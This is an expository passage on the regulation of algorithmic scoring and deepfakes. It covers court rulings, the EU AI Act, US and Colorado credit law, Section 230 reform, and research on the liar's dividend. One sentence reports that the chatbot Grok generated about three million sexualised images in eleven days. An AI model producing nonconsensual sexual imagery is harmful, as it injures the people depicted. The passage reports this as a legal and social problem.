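The philosopher John Danaher discussed the article on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He favoured the proposals overall and agreed with the reply about gaming, adding that a system which is easy to game probably needs improving. But he doubted that people would use their new rights, since they already have more information than they can handle. He also worried that power would pass to the experts who understand the systems rather than to the people being scored. The FTC's audits would largely avoid the first problem, since they don't depend on anyone filing a complaint, but they would give experts even more power. Interactive modelling is the proposal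 least affected by either problem, because borrowers have an obvious reason to use it and don't need an expert to do so.

Later in 2014 the law professor Tal Zarsky published a response, "Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society", in which he objected to the way the article treats discrimination. Citron and Pasquale had used his earlier work to argue that companies could tell the public what kinds of data they use without much risk. Zarsky argued that critics use the word "discrimination" for several problems and should say which one they mean before they pick a remedy. He also argued that automation can reduce discrimination by leaving less to the discretion of biased officials. Citron and Pasquale had already rejected the claim that automation removes bias, because people choose the data and the variables. Both points can be true of the same system, so it is useful to compare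 a particular score with the loan officers it replaced.

Test results alone may not be enough to draw Zarsky's distinction. A lender might choose a variable *because* it tracks race, or it might use accurate data that reflects earlier discrimination, and the results could look identical. A regulator would need the programmers' notes to tell the two cases apart.

### Courts and scores in the United States and Europe

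In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a court's use of a score, which is subject to due process. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis, like a borrower under the 1970 credit law, could correct the answers that went into the program but not examine how it weighed them. The court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check those answers. It said that judges must not treat the score as decisive, and it required written warnings about the secret formula and possible bias against minorities.

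European courts have gone further. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower couldn't get an explanation of the score, since the bank hadn't calculated it. The ruling extends individual rights to Citron and Pasquale's calculation stage, but it doesn't provide for testing by a regulator.

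In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman. A phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. That is close to interactive modelling, except that the company chooses which changes to describe. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the person may see. Citron and Pasquale's neutral expert would have a similar role.

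The EU's AI Act comes nearest to their proposal for regulators. It classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that build such systems will have to check their data for bias and keep automatic logs, and banks will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using them. Authorities can demand the training data and, if other checks aren't enough, the source code. But the builders mostly certify their own systems, whereas the article proposed independent licensing. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

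### American credit law since 2025

American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said that a lender couldn't give vague reasons just because its algorithm was complicated. The law still doesn't require lenders to say what would have changed the result.

But the federal government has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it as far as the law allowed. A year later the CFPB issued a rule, effective July 21, 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact. The bureau had already told Congress that its examiners were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). By August the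 FTC, which was supposed to run the tests, had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

This makes the third step in the regulator's procedure much less useful. Even if a tester found that a score rejects far more black applicants than white applicants with the same repayment record, that finding alone would no longer establish a violation of the act. The programmers' notes would become more important as evidence of intent, but programmers rarely record that they meant to discriminate.

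The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued the CFPB over the change on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Disparate-impact liability remains in housing law and in many states, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Mortgage lenders have sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, which they say pushes them towards decisions based on race, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

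### What Colorado kept and dropped

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and write impact assessments, but it never took effect. In May 2026, after pressure from industry and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI, the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops both requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Those requirements were the part of the 2024 law that most resembled Citron and Pasquale's risk assessments.

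Most of what remains concerns individuals. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company that uses automated technology to help refuse someone a loan, job, home or insurance policy must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask which system was used and what kinds of data it drew on, and can correct wrong data. They can also ask for a human review, but the company must provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the computer's answer. The company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so.

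The law expressly doesn't require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A borrower in Colorado will be able to correct the facts and ask a person to reconsider the loan, but she still won't be able to require a correction to the score itself, just as borrowers couldn't in 1970. She can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

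The law applies from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general was still drafting its rules in October 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another twelve months. Crenshaw (2026), writing on its behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

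## Deepfakes and who can be made to answer for them

### The harms Chesney and Citron expected

In March 2018 a fake picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, went viral. It appeared to show her ripping up the US Constitution, but in the real picture she was ripping up a shooting target. Journalists soon exposed the fake, because the original was easy to find, the story was already national news and the forgery was poor. Chesney and Citron (2019) opened *Deep Fakes* with this case and warned that later victims would not be so lucky.

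Chesney and Citron expected people to use deepfakes to extort money, to put someone's face into pornography, or to ruin a rival by showing him using drugs or shouting racial abuse. Ordinary people were already at risk. One man said online that he had made a "pretty good" sex video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Chesney and Citron predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would be female.

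A fake does the most damage just before a decision that nobody can reverse. If a compromising video of a young athlete appears as a sports draft begins, cautious teams will choose other players, and he can't get his place back when the video turns out to be false. Elections are vulnerable in the same way. In 2017 Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, altered some and released them, but his staff and reporters had enough time to point out the flaws. Chesney and Citron thought that well-timed deepfakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

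They also worried about the effect of deepfakes on public debate, because people like to share what is new and shocking. They cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter in which false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. They saw risks to national security too. A fake video of American soldiers killing civilians could provoke attacks on real soldiers, and one released during a summit could make it politically impossible for a government to sign an agreement.

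The liar's dividend is the benefit that liars get from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Suppose someone films a mayor taking a bribe. Once voters know that software can fabricate such a video, the mayor can say this one is fake, and some of them will believe him. Chesney and Citron point out that his lie becomes more plausible as the public comes to understand deepfakes better. Teaching people about deepfakes therefore also helps those who want to deny real evidence.

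### Why they rejected a ban

Chesney and Citron rejected a ban on all deepfakes because it would cover synthetic voices for people paralysed by ALS and films that recreate dead actors. They also rejected a narrower ban on fakes that were meant to deceive and did serious harm, because an official could use it to prosecute people who parodied him while ignoring fakes that helped his party.

After *Alvarez*, the courts would probably have struck down a general ban on deepfakes. Chesney and Citron therefore looked at whom a victim could hold responsible under existing law.

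### Suing the maker or the platform

The victim can sue the maker for defamation. A private person may only have to show that the maker was negligent, while a public figure must prove a knowing or reckless falsehood under *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Someone who fabricates a video usually knows that it's false, so knowledge should be easier to prove than in most libel cases. A victim of a fake sex video could also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. If she took the source photograph herself, she may have a copyright claim, although the maker could claim fair use.

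Privacy law offers limited help to victims of deepfakes. A claim for publishing private facts doesn't cover a fake made from public photographs, because such a fake reveals no private fact. A claim for using someone's likeness generally requires commercial gain, and a vengeful former partner rarely makes money from the video.

All of these claims fail if the victim can't find the maker. He may have hidden his identity or live abroad, and even if she finds him, he may have no money to pay her. The lawsuit may also draw more attention to the video, unless the court lets her sue under a pseudonym.

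The platform is easier to find, but Section 230 generally protects it. *How to Fix Section 230* (Citron, 2023) describes the case of Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend put fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, with nude photographs and invitations to act out rape fantasies. Over ten months, 1,400 men confronted Herrick. Grindr answered his complaints with only an automatic thank-you message. His lawyer argued that the app was badly designed because it couldn't identify and block abusive users, but the courts dismissed the case under Section 230, so no one had to establish what Grindr could have done.

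### Prosecutors and regulators

Prison may deter a deepfake maker who has no money to lose in a lawsuit, and the police have better means of tracing him. Federal law punishes cyberstalking with up to five years in prison, and several states punish people who impersonate someone online to harm or defraud them. But Chesney and Citron found that local police often lacked the training to pursue online abuse. Courts had also struck down laws against lying in election campaigns, and a foreign intelligence officer who never travels to the United States has little reason to fear its prosecutors.

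They thought that federal regulators could do even less:

- The FTC could act against a deepfake that advertised a product. A former head of its consumer protection bureau doubted that it could act against fake news, which sells an idea.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had authority over radio and television but apparently not over posts on social media.
- The Federal Election Commission (FEC) dealt with who paid for campaign advertising and not with whether it was true. A raw clip of a candidate might not count as advertising at all.

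They recommended economic sanctions against foreign governments. They wanted the president to declare a national emergency over foreign attempts to inject false information into American politics, so that the government could impose sanctions without having to show that anyone had hacked a computer.

### Recording your life as an alibi

If neither the law nor detection software worked, people might protect themselves by recording everything they did. Chesney and Citron predicted that companies would sell "immutable life logs", records of a customer's movements and surroundings that nobody could alter. A politician accused of taking a bribe in a hotel could then prove she had been at home.

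They didn't want this to become normal. Employers might require it of their staff, and people who refused would seem to have something to hide and would still appear in other people's recordings. The company would hold an enormous record of human behaviour that it might be tempted to sell and that investigators would want to search. In effect, innocent people would give up their privacy to disprove lies that others might tell about them.

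### How Citron's plan for Section 230 changed

Citron's main proposal is to make platforms' immunity conditional. In *The Internet Will Not Break*, Citron and Wittes (2017) first asked the courts to read Section 230 more narrowly. Because the section's heading refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking of offensive material, they argued that it should protect sites that try to restrict abuse, even carelessly, but not sites designed to host it. If the courts refused, they wanted Congress to change the statute so that a platform would keep its immunity only if it took "reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services".

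A platform that lost its immunity would have to answer a victim's claim, such as one for defamation, but she would still have to prove it before the platform owed her anything.

In 2019 Chesney and Citron applied this plan to deepfakes. What counted as reasonable would depend on the platform and the available technology, so a company would have few duties while detection was poor and more as detection improved. They also suggested ways to limit the harm if the plan went wrong. Congress could cap damages, make the law expire unless renewed, and collect data on what platforms removed. Courts could quickly dismiss suits meant to silence lawful speech, and the law could require victims to complain to the platform before suing.

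Neither version specified what the reasonable steps were. A jury would decide that later, so a platform might delete anything risky to avoid liability. By 2023 Citron had seen platforms respond similarly to FOSTA, a vaguely worded 2018 law that removed immunity for some sex trafficking claims. Platforms took down lawful sexual expression, while federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence in only two cases.

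In *How to Fix Section 230* Citron therefore narrowed the plan to cases about intimate images, cyberstalking and online harassment. Congress would list the steps:

1. Give people a way to report abuse.
2. Have a process for dealing with the reports.
3. Try to stop the abuse from happening again.
4. Keep records that would help a victim identify the abuser.
5. Remove intimate images, real or fake, that someone has shared without the subject's consent.
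6. Remove material that a court has found unlawful.

The FTC or another agency could update the details. Separately, a site that deliberately solicited such abuse or kept it online would lose its immunity altogether.

Under this plan, the judge could not have dismissed Herrick's case so early. Herrick's lawyers could have demanded Grindr's records, and a jury would have decided whether the company had taken the listed steps.

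The main objection is that platforms would remove lawful speech. A trial is expensive even for a company that wins, so a platform might delete any post that someone reports, even if that person just dislikes it. Citron accepts that this would sometimes happen but thinks the risk is worth taking. She replies that abuse also silences people, so protecting victims could lead to more speech overall.

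Her evidence for this reply is limited. In Jonathon Penney's survey of 1,296 American adults, 87% said a law against cyber harassment would either make them more likely to speak online or have no effect, so the figure doesn't show how many would speak more. Women were more likely than men to say they would take part more. In later experiments, which Citron calls preliminary, people also said they would be more willing to express themselves intimately if platforms protected their privacy. But none of these studies measured how many lawful posts a platform would delete to avoid being sued.

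Jeff Kosseff (2023), in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?*, thought the new plan was less dangerous to speech than the 2017 one. He worried most that regulators with ties to the largest companies would write rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow. He considered exempting small platforms but acknowledged Citron's evidence that they can do serious harm. She had found 40 sites devoted to nonconsensual intimate images in 2013, and reports more than 9,500 for 2020.

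A critic at Above the Law rejected Citron's premise that websites have no incentive to act without a legal threat. Large social networks do have advertisers and reputations to protect, but those incentives don't help much with a site that makes its money from the abuse.

The courts haven't adopted the narrower reading that Citron and Wittes wanted. X Corp. told the Supreme Court in its *Doe v. Twitter* brief (2026) that courts had unanimously rejected the narrower readings proposed by the people suing it. That is one side's account, but it matches Citron's complaint about how broadly judges apply the law.

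### A sexual deepfake of a private person

Suppose that a nurse's former classmate makes a realistic sex video from her public photographs and posts it on a large social network.

In early 2019 her quickest option might have been to send the network a copyright notice, if she had taken one of the photographs herself, because Section 230 doesn't cover intellectual property claims. Otherwise she would have depended on the network's own rules. She could have sued the classmate, if she could identify him, but not the network. Prosecutors would have had to fit the case into a law on stalking or impersonation. A few states then began to pass laws on deepfakes, starting with Virginia, which extended its law on intimate images to fabricated ones in July 2019.

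By December 2026 she has a much better remedy. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such a video, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. She can make that request without knowing who made the video, and the network must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

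The Act puts Citron's fifth step into law but enforces it differently. The FTC can penalise a platform that ignores requests, whereas Citron would have let the victim sue. If the FTC does nothing, the nurse can't use the Act to sue the network herself. A site hosted abroad may ignore both the FTC and the nurse.

Lawful speech also remains at risk. Platforms are not liable for removing lawful material in good faith, so deleting a post is safer for them than investigating it. In 2019 Chesney and Citron said that a platform should tell users when it removes a suspected deepfake and let them challenge the decision. This proposal applied Citron's technological due process to private companies. The Act does not require platforms to do either. Citron's group, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, welcomed the new crime but warned that people would misuse the removal procedure.

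The DEFIANCE bill, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let the nurse sue the classmate for $150,000 without proving how much she had lost. It would also help her keep her name out of the case, but she would still have to find him.

None of these American measures is aimed mainly at the company whose software made the video. The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps since December 2, 2026, under the same amendment to the AI Act that postponed the duties for credit scoring. EU regulators can act against an app's supplier without first identifying everyone who used it. In the United States, a company whose chatbot generates the image might find it harder to rely on Section 230, which protects companies from liability only for material that someone else provided.

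### A fake of a candidate on the eve of an election

Now suppose that, the night before an election, someone posts a fabricated recording of a candidate admitting that she took bribes.

In early 2019 the candidate could have sued the deepfake's maker for defamation, but a judgment would have come long after the vote. Section 230 protected the platform, and federal regulators had little authority over the post. That September, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A prosecution would also have come too late to help her.

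Many more states had passed laws on election deepfakes by 2026, but some have failed in court. One California law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes, and another restricted their distribution. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first under Section 230 and the second under the First Amendment. One plaintiff had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, the kind of speech Chesney and Citron had worried a ban would catch.

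The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply, because the recording isn't sexual. The NO FAKES bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness and require platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a notice. It would count as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 wouldn't block it. But it has exceptions for news, commentary and satire, and a platform would have to decide overnight whether one of them applied.

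Citron's 2023 plan wouldn't help the candidate much either. It leaves the platform's immunity in place unless the recording is part of stalking or harassment, whereas the 2017 version covered every unlawful use of a platform, including defamation.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden discouraged them from voting. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. The FCC could act because the fake arrived by telephone, a route that Chesney and Citron hadn't considered when they discussed the agency.

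### Which predictions came true

Chesney and Citron were right that deepfakes would be used for sexual abuse. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were nonconsensual pornography. The tools have since become much easier to use. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026.

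They were right about fraud as well. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the finance chief and other colleagues he recognised were all deepfakes.

The evidence on elections is weaker. Jeffrey Westling, then at the think tank R Street Institute, argued in 2019 that people had learned to be wary of doctored photographs and would learn to judge video by its source and context. In 2026 Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, also argued that the fear of political deception had been overstated.

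Research gives them some support. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested a fabricated political scandal on 5,750 Americans. Up to half found the deepfake video credible, but text and audio versions of the same story were about as convincing.

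The clearest warning on the other side came from Slovakia in 2023. Two days before the parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, and it would be very hard to show either way, so the prediction that a deepfake would tip an election remains unproven. But the sceptics' case barely addresses the women in fake sex videos, who are harmed even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

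Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend more directly in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), which reports five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals involving politicians. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story fake, either by saying that nobody could know what was true any more or by blaming political opponents. Others read an apology or a simple denial, or no response.

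Across all five experiments, 11,820 people read text descriptions of the scandals. Two of the experiments also showed video, to 3,467 people. When people had only read about the scandal, a politician who falsely claimed it was fake got more support than one who apologized or stayed silent, and at least as much as one who simply denied it. Both versions of the lie increased support across party lines.

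The lie helped politicians in only one of the two video experiments, and only when they blamed opponents. This fits poorly with Chesney and Citron's theory, which was about people denying genuine recordings. The results also only partly supported their explanation that the lie works by making people doubt real evidence. Schiff and colleagues found mixed effects on whether participants believed the scandal, and generally no loss of trust in the media. Some voters may have wanted an excuse to keep supporting the politician.

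The result for video could change as people see more convincing fakes. In one of the experiments, a fact-check wiped out what the politician had gained by lying, which suggests that fact-checking is a fairly easy defence for now.
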